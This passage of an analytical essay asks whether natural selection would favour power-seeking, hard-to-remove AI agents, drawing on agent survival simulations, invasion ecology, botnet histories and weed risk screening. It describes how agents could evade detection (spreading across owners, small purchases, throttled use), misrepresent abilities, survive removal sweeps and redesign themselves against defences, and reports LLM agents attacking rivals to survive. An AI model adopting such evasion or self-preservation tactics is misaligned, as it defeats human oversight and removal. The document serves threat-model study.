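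Parasites and hyper-parasites both depend on their victims, so their success tends to limit itself. As a parasite becomes more common, it has fewer hosts to borrow from, and a hyper-parasite gains nothing extra once the parasites are gone. An AI agent that relies on stolen access keys would face the same problem if many other agents were stealing from the same few companies.

Tierra can't show whether hoarding resources helps a program spread, because its programs couldn't save processor time or use it to protect themselves. The system removed the oldest programs and those that made the most errors, regardless of how much processor time they had captured. An AI agent, however, can keep money for months, pay for a second server or hire someone to help it. Tierra is therefore good evidence that exploitative programs can fill a population without any drive to accumulate resources, but weak evidence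 that accumulating them doesn't help.

### Language-model agents competing for energy

Unlike Tierra's programs, language models have habits learned from human writing. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents based on eight models into a simulated world of 30 by 30 squares. Staying still used 1 unit of energy, moving used 2, and a food source supplied 50. An agent with 150 units could use them to reproduce. Agents could also give energy to a neighbour, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions explained these rules but set no goal.

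The best-known result comes from a much smaller set-up, in which Masumori and Ikegami put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and those based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50%. Agents based on the other five models never attacked. Those based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku shared their energy in 83.3% of trials.

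All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each model had six trials and that GPT-4o attacked in five of them. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game," its rate fell to 16.7%, or one in six. With so few trials, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the sentence had no effect. The difference between the models that attacked most and those that never did is more convincing, but the exact rates are unreliable.

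The trials are also weak evidence about power-seeking. Both agents were starving, so *Human Values Matter* would class their attacks as self-preservation. The attacks also couldn't have helped an agent multiply, because the winner would have at most 40 units, far short of the 150 it needed to reproduce, and with no food it would still die a little later. In another test, GPT-4o agents told to reach a treasure always did so when the path was safe, but only a third obeyed when the path crossed lethal poison. That result also shows a tendency to avoid death, but it doesn't show whether the agents would gather power.

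Experiments with food and larger populations of up to 60 agents came closer to a test of fitness. GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. GPT-4.1-mini agents tried to reproduce frequently and shared little, but did not attack. An agent can therefore have an urge to copy itself without being willing to attack. In a separate experiment without attacks or sharing, most GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced as soon as they had enough resources, while a substantial minority saved up much more first. But the agents had no inherited differences in disposition, so selection could not favor one disposition over another. The simulation shows how some models behave under pressure, but not whether the aggressive ones would replace the others.

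In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), five agents gained energy by answering exam questions and used it up with every word they generated, with larger models using more per word. When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, the three smallest models lasted all 30 rounds in every run. The two larger ones lasted 14 and 5.2 rounds on average, because they used far more energy than they gained. Most of this disadvantage came from the higher rate set for larger models, since every agent survived when all models used energy at the same rate per word.

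Hansen and colleagues also let agents spend 10 units to sabotage a job so that nobody could earn anything from it. Only one model did so, four times in all, with no clear effect on any agent's survival. Sabotage offered little benefit here because it denied energy to others without giving any to the saboteur, who gained only if weaker rivals later made jobs easier to win.

*TerraLingua* (2026) added inheritance. Its agents passed their personality scores, including one for dominance, to their offspring with random changes. Antagonistic acts were rare in all conditions. Groups were most aggressive when food was plentiful, and those populations lasted 419 time steps on average, compared with 1,671 in the main condition, where food was scarce. However, the agents with plenty of food also had longer memories, and populations with longer memories were shorter-lived even when food was scarce.

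Individual agents were most aggressive when they couldn't read each other's notes, and populations in that condition lasted longest, at 2,251 steps. Aggression therefore has no simple relationship with how long a population survives. Population lifetimes also can't show whether dominant agents had more offspring than their neighbours. Comparing dominance scores across generations would test that directly.

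### What a market selects for

The clearest demonstration so far of selection among language-model agents involves no contest for power. In October 2026, in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues set up populations of 20 agents to solve arithmetic problems. All the agents used the same model and differed only in their instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using an altered copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors.

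In one market, agents started with 1,000 units. They earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they generated. An agent that used 309 tokens per question, the average at the start, would go bankrupt in the fifth round. By round 25 the average had fallen to 160. An agent that used 160 from the start would last until the seventeenth round. Accuracy also fell, from 37% to 10%, because models make more arithmetic mistakes when they don't write out their working. In a second market, which fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose to 94%.

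Nobody told the agents how they earned money or that they could go bankrupt, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. The change therefore came from selection among instructions, not planning by the agents. To check whether the rewriting process was responsible, Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations in which agents disappeared at random. Accuracy in those populations rose to 67%, though the rise could have been chance. Rewriting alone therefore can't explain the fall to 10%.

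In this market the thrifty agents won, as the short programs did in Tierra. But agents couldn't take money from each other, so greedy ones never had a chance to compete. Accuracy also fell, even though nothing penalised it. This result matters more for power-seeking, because selection for one trait can change another that depends on the same underlying process. If persistent agents also tend to collect more access than they need, a market that rewards persistence could make power-seeking common even if premise 5 is false of power-seeking and it slightly harms the agents.

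Masumori and colleagues' OpenLife project came closer to an open environment, running six agents online for about twelve weeks. In late April 2026, the researchers removed a default instruction that told the agents not to pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition or power-seeking. The agents became much more active on their own initiative. None earned enough to cover its expenses before its starting money ran out, so the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. Their first income was $5, from a stranger who bought one agent's book of essays.

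The researchers saw no attempts to capture resources or escape containment. This is mildly reassuring about the agents' inclinations, but people monitored the agents and could stop any of them, and the agents knew or could find out that they were part of an experiment. The result also suggests that lack of ability was a more immediate obstacle. Sign-up checks and blocked payment channels kept the agents poor, and an agent that can't cover its running costs honestly may also be unable to seize many resources.

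### When extra gains outweigh extra losses

In all these cases, population growth depends on gains minus losses. Seeking power could increase an agent's gains, but it could also make the agent more likely to be detected and shut down.

In an invented example, every 100 modest agents add 30 new ones per period and lose 25. Every 100 power-seeking agents add 40, because they take over more machines, but lose 45, because people notice them. If the defenders are weak, the power-seeking agents lose only 30. The modest agents still lose 25, assuming most of their losses come from budgets running out.

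| Type of agent | Gains | Losses | Net growth per period | 100 agents after 20 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.30 | 0.25 | +0.05 | 265 |
| Grasping, alert defenders | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 36 |
| Grasping, weak defenders | 0.40 | 0.30 | +0.10 | 673 |

When defenders are alert, the grasping agents dwindle even though they are better at acquiring machines. When defenders are weak, the same agents make up 72% of the population after 20 periods. As with the bluebirds, whether the trait helps or hurts depends on the conditions.

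Grasping agents increase if their loss rate is below 0.40, but they outgrow the modest ones only if it is below 0.35. Between those rates, their number grows but their share of the population shrinks. At a loss rate of 0.37, for example, 100 grasping agents would grow to 181 after 20 periods, but selection would still be working against power-seeking, because their share would fall from 50% to 41%. People worried about harm should track the number of grasping agents rather than their share, which is the measure to use for testing premise 5.

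Removing more agents doesn't help much against power-seeking unless defenders can tell power-seeking agents from others. If they removed an extra 10 of every 100 agents of both kinds, both populations would grow more slowly or shrink, but the difference between their growth rates would stay the same. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a more elaborate model of human and AI populations under natural selection. In that model, if targeting falls below a minimum accuracy, selection favours AIs with no alignment, meaning no behaviour that benefits humans.

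The loss rate may also change as power-seeking agents become common, because people might not notice a few of them but would start looking if there were many. Suppose their extra losses, compared with modest agents, rise steadily from 0.05 when they are rare to 0.20 when they are the whole population. Their extra gain is 0.10, so they spread until they make up a third of the population, when both types grow equally fast. Selection could therefore produce a lasting minority of power-seeking agents. That is a smaller share than Hendrycks predicts, but they could still do a lot of damage.

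### Taking without being noticed

The example assumes that agents which take more also attract more attention. A capable agent might avoid that attention by renting servers under several names, keeping each purchase small, and using machines whose owners rarely check them. If it still gained 0.40 but lost only 0.27, it would grow by 0.13 per period, more than twice as fast as the modest agents, even if defenders reliably removed clumsier ones.

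This is a serious objection because people already acquire computing power this way. Crawley and Tanaka point to cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. OpenAI's agents also edited DseWiki publicly for about four weeks before any computer linked to the company visited the site. Agents trying to hide could presumably have lasted longer.

An agent can also gain resources by deceiving the people or systems that allocate them. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts by doing so. No agent died or reproduced, so the deception arose through learning, not selection.

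Boudry replies to such worries that deception has so far lowered an AI system's fitness, because laboratories retrain models that show it and select against it in later releases. That is a good answer for deception that laboratories detect, but it doesn't show how common undetected deception is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue, in a passage Boudry quotes, that any imperfect method of control will select for the ability to get around it. The number of known cases could then fall while discreet power-seeking became more common.

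To stay unnoticed, however, an agent has to take less than it otherwise could. Someone pays for every server, and an owner is more likely to investigate a machine that has become very slow than one that is slightly slow. Some cryptojacking programs therefore limit how much of a computer they use. If similar caution reduced an agent's gains from 0.40 to 0.34, with losses of 0.27, it would grow by 0.07 and still narrowly outgrow the modest agents. If caution reduced its gains to 0.31, it would fall behind them. A more skilled agent should have to give up less, but the amount it can take unnoticed probably has a limit, at least while people keep checking their bills.

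An agent may not need to hide if it acquires resources legally and its owner profits, as in Hendrycks's account of competing companies. Power may then even reduce its losses. But people choose which agents to keep in this example, so it doesn't show what would happen if they didn't.

Premise 5 therefore needs two conditions. Power-seeking raises fitness only if agents use what they take to make more copies or reduce their losses, and only if the benefit exceeds the extra losses that power-seeking causes. Capable agents can meet the second condition more easily if they hide their power-seeking, but hiding it doesn't help them meet the first. So where defenders are alert, power-seeking should persist mainly in agents that are also good at concealing it. Investigators could check this by auditing a random sample of agents instead of waiting for some to attract attention.

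## What makes an agent hard to remove

Premise 5 also predicts that resilience will raise fitness once people no longer control which agents multiply. This half of the premise looks safer than the other, partly because of its wording. If "resilient" only means "still running after people tried to remove it", then the prediction that removal favours resilient agents is true by definition, and no observation could count against it.

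A prediction about which agents will survive a removal campaign can be tested if it names a trait that someone can measure beforehand. For example, a researcher could record how many kinds of machine each type of agent can run on, then predict that the types that run on the most kinds will last longest. The prediction would be wrong if other types lasted longer. The researcher could also use the results of one campaign to predict which types will survive the next.

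Resilience has more than one meaning in ecology. C. S. Holling, who popularized the term in 1973, later contrasted how fast a system returns to normal after a disturbance with how much disturbance it can take before it becomes a different kind of system. One population of agents might lose 95% of its copies in every sweep and regrow within a week, while another might lose almost none for years until a single change wipes it out.

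A population can also be more resilient than any of its members. Annual plants die within a year, but a field of them can be almost impossible to clear. Selection doesn't necessarily produce this resilience. For example, variety among agents may protect the population, but selection spreads it only if it helps some types leave more copies than others.

At least five measurable traits could make agents hard to remove, and each has a cost.

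| Trait | What to measure before a removal attempt | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of varied conditions | The share of unfamiliar systems on which the agent keeps working | More software to carry and maintain |
| Dormancy | How long a stored copy can wait and still restart | Stored copies don't multiply |
| Many dispersed copies | The number of separate owners and providers that host it | Every running copy needs computing power |
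| Fast recovery | The time a few copies take to double in number | Rapid growth uses up money and spare machines |
| Change under pressure | How much copies differ, and whether their copies inherit the differences | Most changes are useless or harmful |

The drawbacks of these traits make it hard for one type to have all five traits. A population can keep some copies in storage while others run, but the stored copies don't add to its growth. Software can probably combine more of these traits than a plant can. The evidence for tolerance comes mainly from the widespread American invaders, many of which cope with high ground and dry soil. A separate literature covers dormancy and dispersal.

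### Seeds that wait

Seeds in the soil may stay alive for years after people weed out the plants they can see. *Persistent soil seed banks promote naturalisation and invasiveness in flowering plants* (Gioria, Carta and colleagues, 2021) compared 2,350 species using records from their native ranges. Species whose seeds can survive in the soil for more than a year were more likely to have naturalized abroad, and had done so in more regions. Among the naturalized species, they were also more likely to be invasive. One weakness is that a single record of long-lived seeds was enough to put a species in this group, so well-studied plants had more chances to qualify.

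The usual explanation is that dormancy protects against bad years. Suppose every seed that sprouts leaves ten seeds in a good year and none in a bad one. If all of a plant's seeds sprout at once, the first bad year wipes out its line. If half of them wait, and the waiting seeds all survive, the line multiplies 5.5-fold in a good year and loses half its seeds in a bad one. But dormancy slows growth in good years. After ten of them in a row, a line whose seeds never wait would be about 400 times as numerous as one that holds half back.

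*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) derives a general rule for a similar gamble. In its model, each individual takes one of two actions, and the environment determines which action works for everyone in that generation. A lineage whose members always take the action more likely to work eventually dies out. If one action works 70% of the time, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 70% of its members take it and 30% take the other.

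Dormancy may do more to keep a plant in place than to help it spread. Moravcová, Carta and colleagues (2022) buried seeds of 59 alien herbs in the Czech Republic and dug some up every year for about eight years (*Long-term seed burial reveals differences in the seed-banking strategies*). Invasive species had more living seeds at first, but lost them sooner. By the end, only one of the 21 invasive species still had many living seeds, while seeds of the 38 naturalized but non-invasive species had generally lasted longer. The typical difference was modest, with half the seeds dead after an estimated 3.7 years in the invasive species and 4.1 years in the others. Moravcová and colleagues don't think this difference explains why some species became invasive.

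A stored copy of an agent could outlast most seeds and would cost almost nothing to keep. Unlike a seed, which carries its own food and sprouts by itself, the copy does nothing until a person or a program starts it. By then, its passwords may have expired, or the developer may have retired the model it relies on. Researchers could test this by restarting stored agents after a year or two to see whether they still work.

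### Removing every last one

Alien species tend to be harder to eradicate once they have spread widely, especially if the response is slow. Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012), in *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, analysed 173 attempts to remove alien plants, invertebrates and plant diseases. About half succeeded. The success rate was 67% where the infested area was smaller than 4,905 hectares and 33% where it was larger. In the larger areas, campaigns that began within 11 months of someone noticing the problem succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 15% for later ones. Campaigns in greenhouses succeeded 92% of the time.

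Pluess and colleagues conclude that species' traits mattered little. But they recorded only the broad kind of organism, how hard it was to identify and which industries it damaged, so their data could hardly have shown otherwise. Even body mass is hard to compare between a fungus and an insect. The study is therefore weak evidence that traits don't matter, though it is good evidence that the size of the infestation and delay in responding do.

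Vertebrates on islands are easier to remove. In *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022) collected records of 1,550 attempts on 998 islands and put the success rate at 88%. That rate leaves out 167 cases in which the animals were gone but later came back. Counting those as failures lowers it to 78%. Failed attempts are also less likely to be recorded.

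The eradication success rate was 73% for mice, 92% for hoofed mammals, and 96% for stoats, mink and their relatives. Mice breed quickly and need little space, so a pair missed in one corner can repopulate an island. This fits the idea that fast recovery makes a species hard to remove. But hunters shot most of the hoofed mammals, while the mouse campaigns relied on poison, so the method may explain part of the difference.

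An agent with many widely dispersed copies is harder to remove, partly because defenders have to find every copy. If they have a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, they will find all of them 90% of the time when there are 10 copies, 37% of the time when there are 100, and almost never when there are 1,000. The number of separate server owners may matter more than the number of copies, because one provider can delete a thousand copies on its own servers at once.

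The faster an agent copies itself, the sooner it recovers from a partial removal. A population that has lost 99% of its copies needs between six and seven doublings to return to its original size, which takes about 20 days if it doubles every three days. If defenders swept once a month, the population would recover fully before each new sweep.

Removal campaigns don't always have to remove everything. *The large‐scale removal of mammalian invasive alien species in Northern Europe* (2016) distinguishes eradication, where no animals are close enough to return, from removal that needs continued work to keep the animals out, and from control, which only keeps numbers down. It judges 12 of 15 large eradication and removal programmes successful, including some that still need buffer zones or regular checks. Most campaigns against AI agents would probably need regular checks, since anyone with a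 saved copy could release the agent again.

### What a 99% sweep leaves behind

Partial removal may also change the population. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that imperfect control selects for ways of evading it. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, their warning draws on bacteria and pests that rapidly evolved resistance to antibiotics and pesticides.

Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 copies have a trait that lets them withstand removal, and a sweep removes 99% of the rest.

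| Moment | Resistant copies | Other copies | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| After the first sweep | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| After regrowth to 10,000 | 909 | 9,091 | 9% |
| After the second sweep | 909 | 91 | 91% |

Each sweep multiplies the ratio of resistant copies to vulnerable ones by 100. A sweep that removes a fraction r of the vulnerable copies multiplies this ratio by 1/(1 − r). Removing half of them only doubles the ratio, so resistant copies would need ten such sweeps to reach half the population. A sweep that removes every copy leaves no survivors, so selection for resistance is strongest when sweeps remove nearly all copies but not every one.

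Resistance may also carry a disadvantage. Rats in Wales that evolved resistance to the poison warfarin needed much more vitamin K, which put some of them at a disadvantage when nobody was using the poison. Suppose resistant agents complete nine doublings in the time others take to complete ten. After a sweep that removed 99% of the others but no resistant agents, the others would need about 66 doublings to regain their original share. A disadvantage of this size would slow the spread of resistance only if sweeps were rare.

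Farmers have long had this problem. *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* (2017) describes a widely accepted belief in agriculture that pesticides stay effective longer if farmers use them to contain pests instead of trying to eradicate them. Its own analysis of drug treatment finds that containment sometimes works better than an aggressive attack but sometimes fails sooner. Containment would be an odd policy for a dangerous agent because it leaves many copies running. And if agents need to work together to grow, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model, the 110 survivors of the first sweep might be too few to recover.

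The argument also depends on the ten resistant copies differing from the rest in a way that their own copies inherit. If all 10,000 are identical, about 100 may survive a sweep by luck, but their descendants will be just as vulnerable, and a second sweep will again remove about 99% of them. If the sweep exploits a weakness that every copy shares, none will survive.

Survivors may also differ in ways they don't pass on. In 1944 the bacteriologist Joseph Bigger found that a few bacteria survived penicillin, yet their descendants were as vulnerable as the original population. Later researchers found that such bacteria are often dormant when the drug arrives. An agent might survive because it was running on a computer that nobody checked. Its copies wouldn't share that advantage unless they also tended to run on unchecked computers.

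An organism that escapes control may still not establish a lasting population, because the ability to get round one control doesn't necessarily help it survive outside. *From domination to partnership* (2026) reports that in the best laboratory system for containing engineered bacteria, about one cell in 100 billion escapes. A litre of dense culture can hold a trillion cells, so about ten might escape. Yet in the few large releases of engineered bacteria into the environment, the bacteria declined rapidly or merged into the resident community, with no sign of runaway growth.

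### The record of worms and botnets

Boudry accepts that removal would select for agents that are harder to remove, and that feral agents would probably be very hard to stamp out. But he argues that neither side would win for good, and cites computer viruses and worms, which he calls a decades-long natural experiment. They have been in the wild since the 1980s, with billions of machines to attack, and haven't taken over the internet. Boudry adds in *What Does AI Want?* that parasites almost never kill off their host populations.

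Some of these programs have lasted a long time. Several of the best known formed botnets, networks of infected machines that criminals control remotely.

| Program | How long it lasted | What kept it going | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | A major outbreak in 2001 that faded over the following months | Web servers that nobody had repaired | Repairs, and restarts that cleared it from memory |
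| Conficker | From 2008, with nearly a million infected machines six years later | Neglected computers | Defenders cut off its operators, and owners slowly replaced their machines |
| Gameover Zeus | 2011 to 2014 | A network without a single centre, and active operators | Police and companies took over its communications |
| Emotet | 2014 to January 2021, then back that November | Criminal customers, and operators who rebuilt it | Police seized its servers and removed it from infected machines |
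| Mirai | From 2016, with variants still spreading years later | Household devices with factory passwords, and published code | Arrests stopped its authors but not the people who had copied it |

The record supports Boudry on the main point. None of these programs won permanently, though some did great damage. The US government put the cost of the 2017 NotPetya attack at about $10 billion. The record also supports the view that removing most copies isn't enough. Before the successful operation against Gameover Zeus, researchers tried to take over the network and came close to controlling nearly all of its machines. But according to the journalist Garrett Graff, a few machines were still in contact with the operators, who used them to send out an update and retake the whole network.

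In that case, the operators changed the program, and machines that had been vulnerable received the change too. The survivors didn't outbreed the others. People also wrote the later versions of Conficker and Mirai. Some viruses alter their own code as they copy themselves, but this mostly changes how they look to security software and doesn't give them new abilities. We can therefore learn a lot from the record about arms races between programmers, but very little about what many generations of selection would do to agents that vary.

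Conficker's long life also had little to do with sophistication. Before the worm appeared, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it first used, and by 2015 its makers had abandoned it. That year Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten found that infected machines were disappearing even more slowly than Windows XP machines in general, and that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference. Conficker lasted because it needed almost nothing from its hosts and many of their owners weren't paying attention. An agent that runs a large model could not run on so few resources, but a very small one might.

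### Agents that redesign themselves

Computer viruses and worms need a programmer to improve them, but an agent that can edit its own instructions or software could improve itself. It could therefore adapt faster than bacteria develop resistance to antibiotics, and more like the people who operate botnets.

Lo and Zhao model how much difference this makes. A population faces a sudden change in its environment, and a small share already behaves in the way that now works best. Under Darwinian evolution, each member's behaviour is fixed, so the population adapts only as this share grows. The rarer the useful behaviour is at the start, the longer adaptation takes. If no member has it, the population never adapts, because the model leaves out mutation. In the example of the sweeps, a population of 10,000 with no resistant copy would be no more resistant after losing 99% of its members.

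Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also pass on what they learn. Each generation closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour. This removes the long wait, because a population can improve even if no member starts with the right behaviour. Under agent-directed evolution, each agent also produces several variants of its behaviour, and an evaluator keeps the best one before learning continues. If learning closes a fifth of the gap each generation, then in the most favourable version of the model, testing four variants as well would typically cut the gap to about a tenth of its size each generation.

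So being identical may be less of an obstacle to the copies' survival than it seems. If one copy finds a way to survive, others can adopt it without descending from that copy, and none has to be resistant beforehand. An agent on DseWiki did something similar on a small scale when it noticed the order in which the moderator was deleting pages.

But the model's assumptions favour the agents. Every variant moves in the right direction, and the evaluator knows which one is best. An agent trying to survive removal would have much poorer information, since removed copies can't report what went wrong. Lo and Zhao also show that when the evaluator has the wrong target, more searching only brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner. Agents that misunderstood why others had disappeared could waste effort guarding against a threat that didn't exist. Selection would eventually correct the mistake,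 but perhaps slowly.

Defenders can also redesign their methods, and Boudry expects them to have well-behaved AI to help, so both sides can adapt faster. Redesigning themselves probably helps the agents most in the first days after a new defence appears, before the defenders have seen how the agents respond.

### Left alone

An agent may also persist because nobody tries hard to remove it. Defenders had cut the Conficker worm off from its operators, and Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers then left infections alone because the worm no longer seemed enough of a threat to justify the work.

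A gene drive is an engineered piece of DNA that spreads because far more than the usual half of an animal's offspring inherit it. A very harmful drive gives resistant animals a large advantage, but *Evading resistance to gene drives* (2021) explains that a drive which does only modest harm may put too little pressure on a population for resistance to spread, even where it already exists. By the same reasoning, an agent that slows a computer by 1% gives the computer's owner little reason to pay for better security.

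This could make some feral agents milder over time. Boudry notes that viruses often become less lethal, and a reader of his essay argues that an AI closely tied to humans would face the same pressure. The best-studied example is the myxoma virus, which Australia released against rabbits in 1950. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, milder strains had become the most common, because rabbits that lived longer gave mosquitoes more time to pass the virus on. Yet these strains still killed roughly 70 to 95% of ordinary rabbits, because selection reduced the harm only as far as it interfered with spreading.

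Public affection can protect an invasive species from removal even when it does harm. In 1997 Italian officials began a trial removal of American grey squirrels, which displace the native red squirrel. Animal-rights groups took the officials to court, and the removal stopped. By the time the courts had cleared the officials, the squirrels had spread too far for eradication to be practical. People can also make removal harder just by living nearby. In Spatz and colleagues' data, the success rate was 82% on inhabited islands and about 90% on uninhabited ones.

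A useful agent could be hard to remove because many people would want to keep it. If thousands of businesses relied on an agent that had begun to copy itself, some would ask to delay its removal or would restore it from a backup. The agent would need no special ability to resist removal, so a test of its technical traits would miss its main protection. Researchers could estimate that protection beforehand by asking how many people would lose something if the agent stopped, and how quickly they could replace it.

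## Whether dangerous agents could be picked out in advance

A developer about to release an agent needs a forecast about that particular agent. Australian quarantine officers make this kind of forecast about plants. Since the late 1990s, anyone importing a plant species new to Australia has had to get it through the Weed Risk Assessment, a questionnaire that scores the plant using what is known about it.

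### A plant's record and its biology

The questionnaire has up to 49 questions in three groups, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Weed risk assessment system*. Questions about history and biogeography cover the climates a plant tolerates and whether it has become a weed elsewhere. Those about undesirable traits cover features such as thorns and toxicity, and those about biology and ecology cover how the plant reproduces, disperses and persists. Most answers are "yes", "no" or "unknown".

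*Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator* gives the thresholds for accepting or rejecting a plant. Officials accept plants that score below one and reject those that score above six. Plants in between stay out of the country until they are evaluated further. The Australian Department of Agriculture also puts a plant in this middle group if fewer than a minimum number of the questions can be answered.

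A plant's record elsewhere predicts weediness better than its biology does. Smith (1999), in *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment*, explains that the prediction comes mainly from the questions about history and biogeography, and that the answers about biology then adjust it. In the original trial, experts rated how weedy each of 370 plant species was in Australia. Scores for history and biogeography alone correlated with these ratings at 0.62, and scores for biology and ecology at 0.50. Combining all the questions raised the correlation only to 0.69.

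An even simpler test, for fish, uses only the match between the climates of a species' old and new homes and whether it has already invaded somewhere else, with no information about its biology. *Risk Analysis and Bioeconomics of Invasive Species to Inform Policy and Management* (Lodge, Simonin and colleagues, 2016) describes how Reuben Keller applied the test to 154 alien freshwater fishes that people had introduced to the continental United States. It would have flagged 74% of the fishes that went on to do major harm, 62% of those that did minor harm, 22% of those that established harmlessly and 16% of those that failed to establish.

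A species' record of invasion is probably so informative because it reflects all of the species' traits at once, including those nobody has measured. But a species that nobody has ever moved has no such record. Lonsdale (2010), in *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways*, describes the main task of weed assessment as judging plants that people want to import and that are not known as weeds anywhere else. Questions about past invasions, which are the most useful ones, have no informative answer for those plants.

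### Why most alarms are false

*Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies* (Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues, 2008) compared results from tests of the questionnaire in places as different as Hawaii, Florida and the Czech Republic. On average, the questionnaire correctly identified 90% of major invaders and 70% of non-invaders, and Gordon and colleagues recommended it as a first screen for new regions.

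Suppose officials use a test this accurate on 1,000 species, 20 of which would become invasive. The test flags 18 of the 20. It also flags 30% of the 980 harmless species, which is 294. Only 18 of the 312 flagged species, or about 6%, would become invasive.

The test flags invaders three times as often as harmless species, so a flag triples the odds that a species is an invader. But those odds were only 1 to 49 at the start. A pass is much more reliable than a flag, since only two of the 688 species that passed are invaders. Their risk has fallen from 2% to about 0.3%.

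Smith published this criticism of the Australian system with Mark Lonsdale and Jim Fortune in 1999. Smith's example assumes that the test correctly classifies 85% of weeds and 85% of non-weeds, and that 2% of introduced plants become weeds. Out of 1,000 plants, officials would reject 164, of which 17 would have become weeds. For most of the rejected plants to be weeds, the test would have to be right more than 98% of the time.

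This problem was hard to see in the original trial because 77% of its 370 species were weeds. With Gordon and colleagues' accuracy figures, about 91% of the species flagged in such a sample would be weeds. At a border where 2% of the plants are invaders, only 6% of those flagged would be invaders. Lonsdale thinks this explains much of a long-running disagreement. Some ecologists call invasions unpredictable and others report tests with impressive accuracy, and both can be right.

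Smith also found that the questionnaire's accuracy varied widely between plant families. In the daisy family, it caught 95% of the weeds but cleared none of the harmless plants in the sample. Among legumes, it correctly identified only 40% of the weeds and 28% of the harmless plants, and left most of the rest for further evaluation. A test of AI agents could similarly seem to detect dangerous agents when it only flags every agent built on a particular model.

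### How many species invade

The share of flagged species that are invaders depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all introduced species that become invasive. The best-known estimate, the ecologist Mark Williamson's "tens rule", is that roughly 10% of species (usually 5% to 20%) get from each stage of an invasion to the next. If 10% of imported species escape, 10% of those establish themselves and 10% of those become pests, one imported species in 1,000 becomes a pest.

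Australian records suggest a higher figure. The Australian Department of Agriculture's *Reasons for the Weed Risk Assessment system* counts close to 29,000 introduced plant species, of which about 3,300 have naturalized. State and territory laws list about 500 of these as noxious weeds, which is 15% of the naturalized species and 1.7% of all introduced species. Smith thought the true rate for deliberate introductions was probably between 2% and 5.6%.

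Other groups depart much further from the tens rule. *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) reports that about half of introduced vertebrates established themselves and about half of those spread, so roughly a quarter became invasive. NE CASC's *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024) summarises Will Pfadenhauer and Bethany Bradley's study of more than 12,000 plant species, which found that on average 17–25% of established alien plants had become invasive. Rates ranged from 7.2% on some continental mainlands to 33% on tropical islands.

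These percentages are not directly comparable. Pfadenhauer and Bradley counted only plants that had already established, while a quarantine officer needs the rate among plants that people propose to import. The definitions of success also differ, since a plant can spread without causing harm or being put on a legal list. Introductions that failed unnoticed are missing from the totals, which makes the rates look higher than they are.

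Caley, Lonsdale and Pheloung (2006), in *Quantifying uncertainty in predictions of invasiveness*, used a range of possible base rates to calculate the chance that a plant with a given Australian score is a weed. The result depended heavily on the base rate. In an earlier version of the analysis, a plant that scored 5 had about a 6% chance of being a weed, with an uncertainty range of zero to 26%.

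Their work also corrects an oversimplification in the earlier criticism by Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune, which had put all the plants that officials did not accept into one group. A plant with a score of 1 had only about a 2% chance of being a weed, and the chance rose steeply at higher scores. Officials who know a plant's score can therefore judge it more accurately than the overall share of false alarms suggests.

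### When false alarms are worth it

Turning away 294 harmless plants to keep out 18 invaders is still worthwhile if the damage from one invader is more than about 16 times the value of one harmless plant (294 divided by 18). This threshold changes with the base rate. The table assumes that the test flags 90% of invaders and 30% of harmless species.

| Base rate | Invaders flagged per 1,000 species | Harmless species flagged | Share of flagged species that are invaders | Refusals pay if one invader costs more than |
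|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the tens rule over three steps) | 0.9 | 300 | 0.3% | 333 harmless species |
| 2% (the worked example) | 18 | 294 | 6% | 16 harmless species |
| 5.4% (assumed in a study of Australian screening) | 49 | 284 | 15% | 6 harmless species |
| 25% (vertebrates in Jeschke and Strayer) | 225 | 225 | 50% | 1 harmless species |

*Risk assessment for invasive species produces net bioeconomic benefits* (Keller, Lodge and Finnoff, 2007) tested whether Australia's screening of ornamental plants pays for itself and found that it does, even though it excludes many harmless species for every invader. O'Donnell (2006), in *More aggressive import screening is cost-effective, says study*, reports that the analysis assumed a base rate of 5.4%. It also made assumptions unfavourable to screening. Its damage estimate consisted largely of herbicide spending and left out costs that are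 harder to measure, such as lost recreation. According to Notre Dame's announcement, *New study demonstrates economic value of invasive species screening programs* (2006), it also used high estimates of what imported plants are worth to the trade.

Lodge and colleagues give two reasons for the result. A new ornamental plant adds little to total sales, because a gardener who can't buy it will usually buy something else. The damage from an invasive species is also extremely high compared with the profit from a typical species in trade. *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator*, a later paper, estimates that the Australian system would make a profit within a decade and save up to 1.8 billion Australian dollars over 50 years.

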